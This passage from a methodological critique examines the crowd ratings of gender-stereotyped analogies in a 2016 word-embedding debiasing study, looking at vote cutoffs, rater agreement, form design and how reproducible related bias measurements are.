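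The number of appropriate pairs also suggests a cutoff of six votes. The paper reports 72 such pairs, but 73 of the listed pairs have at least five "appropriate" votes, so the cutoff can't be five. A cutoff of six gives 71, and one of the two unlisted pairs could be the 72nd. The researchers probably counted only true majorities but described the cutoff wrongly. However, their figure of example stereotypes includes hairdresser and barber, a pair with exactly five votes, so they didn't use a cutoff of six consistently.

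The next table shows how many pairs count as stereotypes at each possible cutoff, based on the published votes. Percentages are out of the 148 listed pairs, so the original figure is 20% here instead of the paper's 19%.

| Stereotype votes needed | Original embedding | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| 9 | 7 (5%) | 0 |
| 8 | 15 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| 7 | 21 (14%) | 7 (5%) |
| 6 | 29 (20%) | 9 (6%) |
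| 5 | 38 (26%) | 13 (9%) |
| 4 | 50 (34%) | 15 (10%) |
| 3 | 59 (40%) | 17 (11%) |
| 2 | 69 (47%) | 28 (19%) |
| 1 | 104 (70%) | 66 (45%) |

The share of stereotyped pairs in the original embedding could be 10% or 40%, depending on how many workers have to agree. Nothing in the votes marks out six as the natural place to stop, since there are eight pairs with six votes and nine with five. The fall after debiasing is much less sensitive to the cutoff. At any cutoff from three votes to seven, the original list has about three times as many stereotyped pairs as the debiased one. (Much of that fall follows from the debiasing formula, whatever the workers thought.)

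The average number of votes does not depend on the cutoff. In the original list, 393 of 1,480 possible votes, or 27%, were for "stereotype". After debiasing, it was 156, or 11%. The 27% is also the right figure to compare with the 21% of judgements that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in the workshop study.

The two lists in the table share 63 pairs, and each shared pair has the same votes on both questions in both lists. This is true even of pairs that divided the workers, such as diva and superstar (four "appropriate" votes and seven "stereotype" votes). Two separate rounds of voting would almost certainly have produced some differences, so the researchers evidently collected one set of votes for each shared pair and used it twice. The fall in stereotypes therefore comes entirely from the 85 pairs unique to each list. With a cutoff of six, 27 of those 85 counted as stereotypes before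 debiasing and 7 afterwards.

The denominator is somewhat arbitrary too. Fifteen of the original pairs, such as queens and kings, are plurals of other definitional pairs on the list, while only one stereotyped pair, vocalist and guitarist, appears in both singular and plural. Counting each of these once gives 28 stereotypes in 132 pairs, or 21%. The change is small, but it shows that the percentage depends on how many obvious family words and job titles the program happens to find.

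### How closely the workers agreed

The paper gives no measure of inter-rater agreement, but the vote totals are enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa. This statistic compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose x of the ten workers marked a pair as a stereotype. The probability that two workers picked at random from the ten gave the same answer is

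[x(x − 1) + (10 − x)(9 − x)] / 90

For a pair with six votes out of ten, the chance that two randomly chosen workers agree is (30 + 12) / 90, or 0.47. For a pair with no votes or ten votes, it is 1. The average over the 148 pairs is 0.748.

That sounds high, but most answers were "no", and people who mostly say no will often agree by accident. If every worker ticked "stereotype" at random 26.6% of the time, two of them would agree with probability

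0.266² + 0.734² = 0.610

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.748 − 0.610) / (1 − 0.610) = 0.35

Researchers commonly label a kappa of this size "fair". *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports a "substantial" kappa of 0.66 for three people who judged gender stereotyping in 50 pairs of English stories, and a slightly higher one for Hindi. A story contains far more evidence than two words do, so some of the gap probably comes from the difference in task.

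The definitional pairs inflate the 2016 agreement figure. Hardly anyone calls niece and nephew a stereotype, so each pair of this kind adds a near-unanimous "no". Removing the 54 pairs that at least nine workers called appropriate leaves the 94 for which the researchers needed a crowd. On those, two workers agree 65% of the time and kappa drops to 0.26.

Easy pairs don't always raise kappa, however. On the debiased list, where 82 of the 148 pairs have no stereotype votes, raw agreement is higher, at 87%, but kappa is only 0.29. Because nearly every answer is "no", chance agreement is already 81%, and the disagreement from a few scattered votes takes up much of the remaining 19 points. Comparing the kappas of two lists is therefore a poor way to tell which raters were more careful.

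Low agreement between individuals also doesn't make their combined votes useless. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, distinguish how well one typical rater matches the rest from how reliable the average of all the raters is. If kappa is treated as the share of the variation in single votes that comes from real differences between pairs, then averaging ten votes cuts the remaining noise to a tenth:

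0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 / 10) = 0.84

For the 94 harder pairs, the same calculation gives 0.78. So the vote totals probably rank pairs from least to most stereotyped fairly well. The cutoff discards much of that information. It groups petite and lanky (seven votes) with midwife and doctor (ten), but separates cupcakes and pizzas (six) from glamorous and flashy (five).

### What the form told the workers

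The rating form in the paper's appendix illustrates "stereotype" with two examples, "tall is to man as short is to woman" and "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman", but doesn't define the term. It then gives six examples of appropriate analogies, including king and queen, brother and sister, and John and Mary.

Several of the pairs that the workers then judged closely matched the examples. Midwife and doctor got ten stereotype votes, and registered nurse and physician got nine, as did nurse and surgeon. These are three of the seven pairs with nine or more votes. Queen and king, sister and brother, and Mary and John were identical to examples of appropriate pairs. A worker could have marked all of these correctly by comparing them with the examples, without thinking about stereotypes.

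The form showed workers doctor and nurse as a model answer just before they rated the pairs. This weakens one of the better arguments for the method, that workers saw a stereotype in nurse and surgeon although nobody had chosen the pair as a test item. The effect on the overall percentage is small. Without the three medical pairs, 26 of 145 would be stereotypes, or 18%.

Examples can also change what workers think the word "stereotype" covers. Men are taller than women on average, so the first example implies that an accurate generalization counts as a stereotype. Workers who drew that conclusion would have had good reason to mark skirts and shorts (nine votes) or softball and baseball (eight), since these pairs partly describe what American women and men wear and play. Without that example, some workers might have applied the word only to beliefs that are false or unfair.

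Research on other crowd tasks suggests that workers rely on examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 crowdsourced datasets and found that, on average, 73% of the examples followed the same short pattern, which workers could easily copy. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people who labelled misogynistic tweets, suggests why. In interviews, workers said they put the instructions ahead of their own values, partly because they feared that the requester would reject their work. Workers with the same fear in the 2016 study would have had no better guide to what the requester wanted than the two sample stereotypes.

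Neither study shows how much the nurse example affected the ratings. The simplest test would be to give half of the workers a form with different examples, but Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Appropriate, nonsensical or stereotyped?

The printed form does not match the two yes/no questions that the paper's main text describes. It has one instruction for workers to check the stereotypes and two identical instructions to check the nonsensical analogies. One of the duplicates presumably should have said "appropriate", because the table of votes has a column with that heading.

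The votes suggest that workers read "appropriate" as the opposite of "stereotyped". All ten saw a stereotype in midwife and doctor, and only one called the pair appropriate. If they had been judging whether the pair makes sense as an analogy, more of them would probably have called it appropriate, since they all recognized the stereotype. No pair in the original list has six or more votes for both "appropriate" and "stereotyped". The "appropriate" votes are therefore a doubtful measure of whether an embedding still produces sensible analogies after debiasing, since workers may have withheld them from sensible analogies they disapproved of.

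An unticked box is harder to interpret. It could mean that a worker saw no stereotype, could not make sense of the pair, or missed it. For example, most of the workers ticked neither box for pink and red, although the researchers list "pink" as a stereotypically female word. The workers probably knew that people associate pink with girls but didn't see red as its male counterpart.

Raters judged the contrast between two words, and the program chose the second word. "Housewife" got nine stereotype votes when the program paired it with "shopkeeper", but two after debiasing, when the program paired it with "homemaker". A low vote can mean either that a word carries no stereotype or that the program paired it with a word that didn't bring the stereotype out.

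The form also doesn't specify whose beliefs the workers should report. The researchers wanted the stereotypes of the workers' culture, but the question on the form is just "Which analogies are stereotypes?" One worker might tick a pair because most Americans believe it, another because it is offensive, and a third because it is untrue.

Later questionnaires are more explicit about this:

| Study | What raters judge |
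|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | How likely "someone" is to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical feature |
| *BanglaBBQ* (2026) | Which group a question points to, as most people in Bangladeshi society would see it |
| *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) | How well a word describes a group in society's view, not the rater's own |
| *StereoTales* (2026) | How acceptable an association is and, separately, whether it is common in the real world |

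The last of these separates two judgements that the 2016 form allowed workers to combine. It also varied the order of the questions between workers, and admitted only people who passed a quiz on the instructions. There is some evidence that asking about other people helps. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites a 2019 study in which workers gave less biased answers to subjective questions when asked to consider how other workers might respond.

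Although Wan and colleagues worded their question carefully, they caution that their ratings may mix knowledge of stereotypes with beliefs about how common a feature is and expectations about how people talk. Similarly, the eight workers who ticked adorable and goofy may have thought that people see women as adorable, that women are more often adorable, or only that writers use the word more for women.

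### Pairs marked both ways, and some odd ones

Ten workers rated the pair hairdresser and barber. Six called it an appropriate analogy and five called it a stereotype, so at least one chose both. In total, 22 of the 148 original pairs have more votes than workers.

A rater could reasonably tick both "appropriate" and "stereotype" for hairdressers and barbers. A barber traditionally cuts men's hair, so the two words differ partly in meaning, but the idea that a hairdresser is a woman is a stereotype. Soprano and baritone (four "appropriate", five "stereotype") are similarly ambiguous, because the words refer to the pitch of a voice and most sopranos are women. A form that let raters pick only one of three options would have hidden this ambiguity.

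A small difference in wording could also change the rating. Workers judged "salon" and "barbershop" an appropriate pair by seven votes to four. After debiasing, the program produced "hair salon" and "barbershop" instead, and workers called that pair a stereotype by six votes to four. Perhaps "salon" alone sounds more upmarket, or perhaps different workers saw the two versions.

Other results are hard to explain as differences of opinion. The debiased list pairs "ma" with "na", which is meaningless, yet eight workers marked the pair as appropriate and seven marked it as a stereotype. At least five must have ticked both. They may have misread the pair as "ma" and "pa", although that would explain the "appropriate" votes better than the "stereotype" votes. "Pa", matched with "mo", got nine "appropriate" votes. Eight workers also accepted "she is to suitor as he is to takeover bid", which makes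 little sense even in business writing.

In the strangest case, salesperson and salesman got seven stereotype votes, while the plural pair, salespeople and salesmen, got none. Inattention, different workers and a mistake in compiling the table are all more likely explanations than a stereotype that applies only in the singular.

Workers rated most of the other singular and plural pairs consistently. Fifteen definitional pairs and one stereotyped pair appear on the original list in both forms, and the two forms never differ by more than one stereotype vote. But the fifteen definitional pairs are easy ones, such as aunt and uncle, which workers would have rated consistently even with little attention. Only vocalist and guitarist, with seven votes in the singular and eight in the plural, required a harder judgement.

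These errors do not explain the fall after debiasing. Two of the nine pairs that still counted as stereotypes are doubtful: "ma" with "na", and colts with mares. A colt is a young male horse, so the program reversed the sexes. The workers gave that pair six votes as appropriate and seven as a stereotype. Leaving out both pairs would make the fall slightly larger.

### Who the workers were

Bolukbasi and colleagues restricted the task to US workers, hoping for "homogeneity and reproducibility", but they report nothing else about the workers, such as their age, sex or race. Such omissions are common. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half gave no information about the people who labelled the data.

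A later study on the same platform, Mechanical Turk, gives an idea of who might have answered. For *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, Hu and Strout (2018) paid five cents a task and did not restrict the task to the United States. Of the 174 people who completed their first questionnaire, 75% lived in the United States, 73% were white and 68% were women. The average age was about 35. The 2016 workers may have been a different mix, but there is no reason to assume they resembled the adult population.

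Hu and Strout wanted to know whether a crowd could warn researchers about stereotypes they had overlooked, so they asked workers to suggest stereotypes that might appear in a collection of photographs. Many answers were vague or very common, and 16% of those in the first round were shorter than three words. For the second round, they rewrote the instructions and listed some obvious stereotypes to avoid, such as a woman cooking, but some workers submitted those anyway. Hu and Strout concluded that the crowd had shown "some modest abilities" and did not recommend their method to others.

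That verdict is only partly relevant to the 2016 ratings, because recognizing a stereotype is easier than inventing an original one. Hu and Strout themselves say that workers would have found straightforward questions like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues easier. Two of their other findings do apply to the 2016 ratings. Workers offered few stereotypes about white people, which Hu and Strout attribute to most of the workers being white. Workers from other cultures also widened the range of stereotypes. One suggested "Women's are not allowed to go outside after 8:00 PM", a rule that an all-American crowd would be unlikely to mention. Bolukbasi and colleagues restricted the 2016 study to one country, which made the ratings more consistent but excluded answers of this kind.

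The mix of workers can matter even within one country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women mark a pair as a stereotype 70% of the time and men 50% of the time. A group of seven women and three men would cast an average of 6.4 votes for "stereotype", and a group of three women and seven men would cast 5.6. With a cutoff of six votes, the pair would usually count as a stereotype for the first group but only about half the time for the second.

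There is still little evidence on how much such differences affect judgements about gender. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypes in Scratch Programming Tutorials* (2025), six people looked for stereotypes in programming lessons for children. Two women noticed more of the implicit stereotypes, while the other four raters mostly found explicit ones such as gendered colour schemes. But two of those four were also women, and the two who noticed more had experience of analysing stereotypes, so experience may explain the difference better than gender does.

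Raters can differ a great deal even after careful selection and training. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic social media comments, the researchers chose raters after three pilot rounds and gave them a written definition of sexism and five categories of comments that mention women without being sexist. Among the three raters for one dialect, the share of comments each marked as sexist still ranged from 33% to 55%, though for another dialect it ranged only from 32% to 36%. The 2016 workers had two examples instead of a definition, so a kappa of 0.35 is not surprising.

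### Is a crowd the right judge?

Defenders of the method can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a stereotype is a shared belief, so the people who share it are the right ones to ask. *StereoDetect* (2025) draws on social psychology to define a stereotype as an overgeneralization about a group that most of a society endorses, and adds that stereotypes differ between societies and change over time. An expert who insisted that Americans don't associate sewing with women would be wrong if most Americans said they did. On this view, the ratings' subjectivity isn't a defect, because they are meant to measure what people think.

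This argument is persuasive, and it also favours reporting the votes over applying a cutoff. If six workers in ten recognize a stereotype, the natural summary is that about 60% of such people do. But ten workers are a very small sample for estimating that share. For a pair with six votes, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, even assuming that the workers were a random sample of Americans, which they were not. For midwife and doctor, with ten votes, the interval starts at about 72%. The study is therefore good evidence that Americans widely recognize its strongest examples, but it provides little evidence about any single pair near the middle.

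Wan and colleagues asked what "someone" would say because people can know a stereotype without endorsing it. Ten votes for midwife and doctor mean that ten people knew the stereotype or saw that the pair resembled the sample answer, but possibly none of them believed that women shouldn't be doctors. *StereoDetect* uses a stricter definition of a stereotype, which requires a society to endorse the belief, and the 2016 votes would not be enough to show that.

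Crowds are also better at confirming that a stereotype exists than at establishing that a list of stereotypes is representative. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of sentences that researchers use to test language models for bias. Crowd workers wrote both sets, and other workers confirmed that each item reflected a real stereotype. If such confirmation were enough to make a set representative, the two tests should rank models similarly. For gender, the correlation between their results was only 0.33, which could be due to chance.

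One test mostly covered personality traits and the other mostly covered behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. Correcting faulty sentences raised the correlation to 0.45, and balancing the kinds of stereotype in each test raised it to 0.67. The workers had judged the individual items well enough, but nobody had asked them whether the collection as a whole was balanced.

The same applies to the 29 stereotyped pairs of 2016. About ten concern jobs, three concern sports, and five or six concern manner or temperament, such as giggle and chuckle. The rest include clothes and cupcakes. The program produced this mixture by searching for pairs like "she" and "he". Wan and colleagues found that the choice of items can even reverse a pattern. Among physical features that people had listed after looking at portraits, raters linked the more masculine ones less with women, with a correlation of −0.61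 between the two ratings. Among features taken from novels, the correlation was +0.27.

### When disagreement is error and when it is information

Many researchers now separate two kinds of disagreement between raters, which used to be treated as noise and removed by majority vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves "error" for labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. When people understand the task but still answer differently, because the item is ambiguous or their views differ, it calls the result "human label variation" and argues that researchers should preserve it. It cites a study of two datasets of human preferences in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the items, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

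By this standard, the split over hairdresser and barber is information, because it shows that Americans disagree about whether the difference between the words comes from meaning or from prejudice. The researchers had not settled the question either, since their own list of gender-specific words includes "barbershop". The votes for "ma" and "na" are errors, since no view about gender could justify them. The one worker who marked mother and father as a stereotype may have made a mistake, or may have been thinking of the different roles people expect of mothers and fathers.

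How researchers should handle a split vote depends on what they want to know. *Web(er) of Hate* notes that a single final label suits a task where everyone should apply the same rule, but is counterproductive in one that aims to record a range of views. The 2016 study has features of both. It asked workers for their perception of the culture, without giving them a rule to apply, and then reduced each set of ten answers to a yes or a no.

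Removing unusual raters has a similar drawback. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, the researchers excluded one rater whose scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with everyone else's. They had set a minimum of 0.4 in advance, and every other rater exceeded 0.5, so this was probably a sensible way to remove careless answers. But the rule would also remove someone who consistently applied a minority view, which would make people appear to agree more than they do.

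Telling the two kinds apart requires each person's answers, but Bolukbasi and colleagues published only totals. Eighteen of the original pairs have exactly one stereotype vote even though nine or ten workers called them appropriate, including "herself" with "himself" and "her" with "his". If one worker cast all eighteen votes, that person probably ticked boxes at random or misunderstood the question, and it would be reasonable to remove the votes. If many workers cast them, they are more likely to be occasional slips. *GENDIS* (2026), which covers YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, keeps every individual label so that this kind of check is possible. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a statistical method for judging whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones.

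High agreement would not have settled the matter either. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, which comes from momentary lapses, from systematic disagreement, which has a stable cause. Averaging more votes reduces only the random kind, and it doesn't correct a mistake that most workers share. If the nurse example led workers to tick every pair containing a nurse, their votes would agree almost perfectly, kappa would rise, and a hundred more workers given the same form would answer the same way.

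## Whether another team would get the same result

Another team could repeat the 2016 work by rerunning the same code on the same vectors, by changing choices that Bolukbasi and colleagues could reasonably have made differently, or by showing the pairs to new raters. Matching the original result in one of these ways doesn't guarantee matching it in the others. For example, the code can return the same 150 pairs every time even if new raters would disagree with the original raters about many of them.

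### Rerunning the code

The gender pairs from 2016 seem to hold up fairly well when someone reruns the search. The Google News vectors are public, and in the list that students at Carleton College rebuilt, the pair midwife and doctor fell just outside the top 150. But these vectors all come from a single training run. As Bolukbasi and colleagues point out in the workshop paper, the 100 billion words of news behind the embedding are not publicly accessible, so outsiders cannot retrain it to see which pairs reappear.

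A later study that reused the analogy task went much less well. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the 2016 debiasing method from gender to race and religion. To show that their embeddings were biased, they used the gender paper's analogy task with words such as "black", "caucasian" and "muslim" in place of "she" and "he". Their mistakes could also happen with gender words, because the procedure is the same. Their published examples reached a large audience when the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of them in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

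As a sensible precaution, Manzini and colleagues trained five embeddings on the same Reddit posts by users in the United States and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five, so that chance in training would not decide the result. They judged the analogies "by viewing them directly" rather than asking a crowd to rate them.

Nissim and colleagues worked out from three successive versions of the paper that Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the query in the first one. They meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to ?" but asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to ?", and found "police" among the top answers. They reported this as "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", the opposite of what the program had returned. Manzini and colleagues confirmed the mistake to Nissim and colleagues, but the example is still in the paper's title.

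The reversed query moves from "criminal" in the wrong direction, yet it still produced an example that looked like evidence of racism. Probably "police" was just a close neighbour of "criminal", and the researchers accepted the result because it matched their expectations. A crowd might also have missed the error, since raters see only the finished analogy, and most of the 2016 workers accepted the reversed pair of colts and mares.

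The second version corrected the query and gave six new examples, but Nissim and colleagues could not tell which formula had produced them. They came closest with 3CosAdd, the standard completion formula. In three of the six cases, Manzini and colleagues had reported a lower-ranked answer instead of the top one. For "muslim is to regressive as christian is to ?", they reported "conservative", which ranked ninth on average across the five embeddings, below "progressive" and "liberal".

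The third version has six different examples. The table gives the average position of each reported answer when Nissim and colleagues ran 3CosAdd on the same five embeddings and allowed input words as answers.

| Question in the third version | Reported answer | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| black is to homeless as caucasian is to ? | servicemen | 211.6 |
| caucasian is to hillbilly as asian is to ? | suburban | 60.6 |
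| asian is to laborer as black is to ? | landowner | 3.0 |
| jew is to greedy as muslim is to ? | powerless | 8.8 |
| christian is to familial as muslim is to ? | warzone | 7,172 |
| muslim is to uneducated as christian is to ? | intellectually | 16.6 |

Four of the six answers are outside the top ten, and Nissim and colleagues could not reproduce four with either of the other two formulas. Random variation in training cannot explain this, because they used the same embeddings that Manzini and colleagues had trained. An unrecorded setting or another mistake is more likely. Manzini and colleagues' paper links to source code and word lists, but these were not enough to reproduce the results. Some of the questions are also loaded. The researchers themselves put "greedy", an insulting stereotype of Jews, in one of them.

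These six examples are very weak evidence of racial bias in the Reddit embeddings, though the embeddings may still have been biased. They also show that a striking analogy can survive two rounds of correction even if no one outside the team can obtain it.

### Changing the gender words

Bolukbasi and colleagues used "she" and "he" to generate analogies, but they could have used "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son". Zhang and colleagues tested how much such a choice matters. They gave each of 320 professions a bias score with each of ten gender pairs and checked whether the profession leaned towards the same gender every time. They did not generate new lists of analogies.

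Zhang and colleagues used three scoring rules. The first subtracts a word's cosine similarity with "he" from its cosine similarity with "she". The second, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, takes the inner product of the word's vector with the gender direction. The third, based on Gonen and Goldberg's test, counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender. Zhang and colleagues treated the ten gender pairs as ten raters and calculated kappa to measure how well they agreed on which way a word leans. They also tried capitalizing the gender pair ("She" and "He") and making the profession plural.

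| Scoring rule | Kappa across ten gender pairs | Changes of gender pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation | Kappa, gender pair with and without capitals | Kappa, singular and plural professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of cosines | 0.45 | 69% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Product with gender direction | 0.42 | 66% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Neighbour count | 0.29 | 71% | 0.39 | 0.56 |

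With the product rule, "surgeon" leans male when the gender pair is "she" and "he", but female when it is "woman" and "man". With the difference of cosines, using "she" and "he", "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female, even though the stereotype should be the same for both words.

Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten gender pairs under the first two rules, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbour count. That is poor consistency for a measuring instrument, though far better than chance. If each pair's direction were an independent coin toss, all ten would agree on about one profession in 500.

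The average cosine of 0.50 between the ten gender differences helps to explain this. If the differences all share one underlying gender direction, each has a cosine of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50) with that direction, and half of its squared length comes from something else, such as the informality of "gal" and "guy" or the other uses of "man". Because of that other half, a word with a weak gender association can lean either way depending on which pair a researcher picks, while a word with a strong association will lean the same way with any of them.

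The 2016 paper contains some evidence that strongly associated words are more stable. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested all ten gender pairs, including "she" and "he", on the words that crowd workers most often suggested as male or female. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 93% for words gendered by definition and from 75% to 91% for stereotypes, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the 320 professions have no strong stereotype, so some of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found may be in words with almost no association with either gender. But the size of the scores also changed a lot, which kappa doesn't measure, so weak associations are not the whole explanation.

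Zhang and colleagues also tried 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits that American society considered desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". Using the difference of cosines, they found an average kappa of only 0.17 between the embedding and the inventory. The kappa was 0.07 for "woman" and "man" and highest, at 0.45, for "mother" and "father". Few people today would call "loyal" a feminine trait, as the inventory does, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean the embedding is wrong. For names of animals, the average kappa was 0.42, even though words such as "hen" and "rooster" differ in sex by definition.

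It is unclear how far these results apply to the generated pairs. The pair score depends on the difference between two words, so it can stay high even if one of them starts to lean towards the other gender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "surgeon" moves from −0.05 to +0.01 while "nurse" stays at +0.20. "Surgeon" now leans slightly female, but "nurse" is still much closer to "she", so the pair could still be on the list. In the workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues say that "man" and "woman" gave "similar but noisier results" for professions. They do not report a list of pairs generated from any other gender words, so it is unknown how many of the 150 pairs would still appear.

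### Random seeds and scoring rules

Word2vec starts with random numbers that depend on a value called a seed, so two runs on the same text can give different vectors. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings, each with a different seed, for every combination of two programs (word2vec and GloVe) and three texts (Wikipedia articles, a Reddit forum about science and another about history). They then calculated bias scores with 23 gender pairs and the same three scoring rules.

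The seeds made little difference to most words. Du and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements match perfectly. Researchers usually call values below 0.5 poor. The correlation was above 0.6 for most words. With word2vec and Wikipedia text, it fell below 0.5 for about one of 10,000 common words and for 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Rarer words and plural gender pairs such as "girls" and "boys" were less stable.

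This is reassuring for scores of individual words, but a list of generated pairs is less stable because a small change in a score can push a pair across the cutoff. Manzini and colleagues kept only what several embeddings had in common, which would be a good remedy if researchers also published the full list.

The scoring rules agreed much less well. For most words and most gender pairs, Du and colleagues found low consistency between the three rules, and the choice between word2vec and GloVe explained 43% of the variation in how consistent a word was. Yet they also report high correlations between the rules, from 0.84 to 0.92. Differences of scale may explain part of this, because the intraclass correlation falls when one rule's scores are more spread out than another's, even if the rules otherwise agree. In the Google News embedding, Zhang and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.053,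 0.239 and 0.431 for the three rules. With those spreads, even perfectly correlated rules would have an intraclass correlation of only 0.56, unless the researchers first put the scores on a common scale. The rules may therefore rank words more similarly than the low consistency suggests.

Du and colleagues seem at first to contradict Zhang and colleagues about gender pairs. They measured how well the 23 pairs work together using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, and in most cases it reached 0.7, the usual minimum for an acceptable test. But alpha rises with the number of items. If r is the average correlation between two of n items with equal spread, then

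α = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 23 gender pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when r is 0.09. Both findings can therefore be right, because any two gender pairs may disagree often while the average over all 23 is fairly dependable. This is a reason to use many pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues did so for debiasing, but they generated the analogies from one pair.

The choice of words to score also matters. Du and colleagues tested the eight-word lists that Caliskan and colleagues had used for topics such as mathematics and family. The mathematics words gave consistent scores in the science forum but often inconsistent ones in the history forum, perhaps because historians use words such as "equation" and "numbers" differently.

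### A test with right answers

English questions like the doctor example have no answer key, so nobody could say which of the 2016 settings gave the correct answer. In Slovene, most occupation names have a masculine and a feminine form. A male tailor is a *krojač* and a female tailor is a *krojačica*. At a conference in Ljubljana in 2020, Supej, Ulčar and colleagues presented a test with 234 such pairs in *Primerjava slovenskih besednih vektorskih vložitev z vidika spola na analogijah poklicev* (a comparison of Slovene word embeddings using occupation analogies). The program started with one form, subtracted one gender, added the other and had to find the matching form.

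Supej and colleagues tried taking the gender step from the words for "man" and "woman" alone and from the average of twelve gender pairs. They also tried reducing every answer to its dictionary form, since Slovene nouns have many endings. The results below are for one embedding, made with a program called fastText, on questions where the feminine form was given and the masculine had to be found.

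| Gender step | Answers as they stand | Answers reduced to dictionary form |
|---|---|---|
| "Man" and "woman" only | 7.7% | 60.7% |
| Average of twelve gender pairs | 73.1% | 78.2% |

So the same vectors could look almost useless or quite good, depending on the settings. In the other direction, from masculine to feminine, results ranged only from 70.5% to 76.1% across the same four settings. A researcher who tried only "man" and "woman" might have concluded that the embedding represented women's occupations far better than men's, when most of the gap came from the settings. Averaging over several gender pairs usually helped in the other embeddings too.

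Another choice was how to treat missing words. One embedding, based on a program called ELMo, had vectors for only 75 of the 234 feminine forms. With the best settings, it found the masculine form for 29% of all the occupations but for 91% of those it had a vector for. Words were not missing at random. Several embeddings lacked the word for a female car mechanic, and masculine forms were missing mostly for jobs that people associate with women, such as sewing.

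When Supej and colleagues looked at the results before removing the input words, the occupation in the question came first in 6% to 93% of cases, depending on the embedding and settings. With the gender step taken from "man" and "woman", the figure for two fastText embeddings of the same text was 14% with 100 numbers per word and 51% with 300. The number of dimensions, which researchers often choose for convenience, can therefore affect whether a program returns "doctor" for a woman. This is another reason not to read that answer as a sign of fairness.

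In the Slovene word2vec embedding, the wrong answers for the female counterpart of "miner" included "Barbie", "witch", "prostitute" and "princess". These are weak evidence of a stereotype about mining, because some feminine words came up for many occupations. "Cook" was among the top ten answers for 44 masculine occupations and "housewife" for 38, while no masculine word appeared more than 14 times in the opposite direction. Supej and colleagues suggest that the same words recurred because the embedding had fewer feminine forms, and that some vectors may be close to a great many others. The pattern may well reflect how Slovene writers describe women. For the English example of the programmer and the homemaker, it would help to know how many other jobs also lead to "homemaker".

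An embedding can score high on this test and still contain stereotypes. For example, it can match "surgeon" to its feminine form but place that form near words for housework. FastText also uses the letters inside words, so similar spelling helps it match the two forms of an occupation. The test is most useful for showing how settings affect the results, because the right answers stay the same when the settings change.

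### Asking new raters

In the 2016 conference paper, 63 pairs appear both before and after debiasing. Workers evidently rated these pairs only once, so we cannot tell from them whether a second group of workers would have agreed with the first.

The workshop paper comes closer, since it used a separate round of ratings on the same platform. Five pairs appear with the same spelling in both papers' published tables.

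| Pair | Stereotype votes, workshop paper | Stereotype votes, conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| surgeon – nurse | 10 | 9 |
| chauffeur – nanny | 10 | 8 |
| architect – interior designer | 10 | 8 |
| gentlemen – ladies | 0 | 0 |
| patriarch – matriarch | 0 | 1 |

All five pairs stayed on the same side of any reasonable cutoff. The small drops from ten are unsurprising, because the workshop paper printed only pairs with ten votes or none, and a pair with ten votes can't go up. The comparison therefore doesn't cover pairs in the middle, where the raters disagreed most.

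A limited search found no later study in which new workers rated the 2016 pairs. Garg and colleagues reused the original occupation scores, so their result does not independently confirm that a new crowd would give the same scores. Hu and Strout cited the agreement between the embedding and the crowd as an established finding and studied stereotypes beyond gender and occupation.

A rough estimate of what a new round of voting would produce can be made from the published votes. It assumes that each pair's share of votes is the chance that a new worker would mark it as a stereotype, and that a pair needs at least six votes out of ten to count as stereotyped. A pair that got six votes in the original would have a 63% chance of getting at least six again, and a pair that got five would have a 38% chance of reaching six or more. About ten of the 148 listed pairs would change classification. Most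 of these changes would cancel out, so the number of stereotyped pairs would usually be between 25 and 36, compared with 29 in the original.

The overall share should therefore be much more repeatable than the verdict on any one borderline pair. But this estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every vote is independent. An unusually strict or lenient worker who rated many pairs would have shifted many votes in the same direction. The estimate also assumes that the other team would use the same form and the same kind of workers. A crowd today might rate the pairs differently because American stereotypes have changed since 2016, which would not be a fault in the original ratings.

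### What a repeatable study would report

The 2016 conference paper includes more of what another team would need to reproduce its results than the study by Manzini and colleagues does, but both leave out important information.

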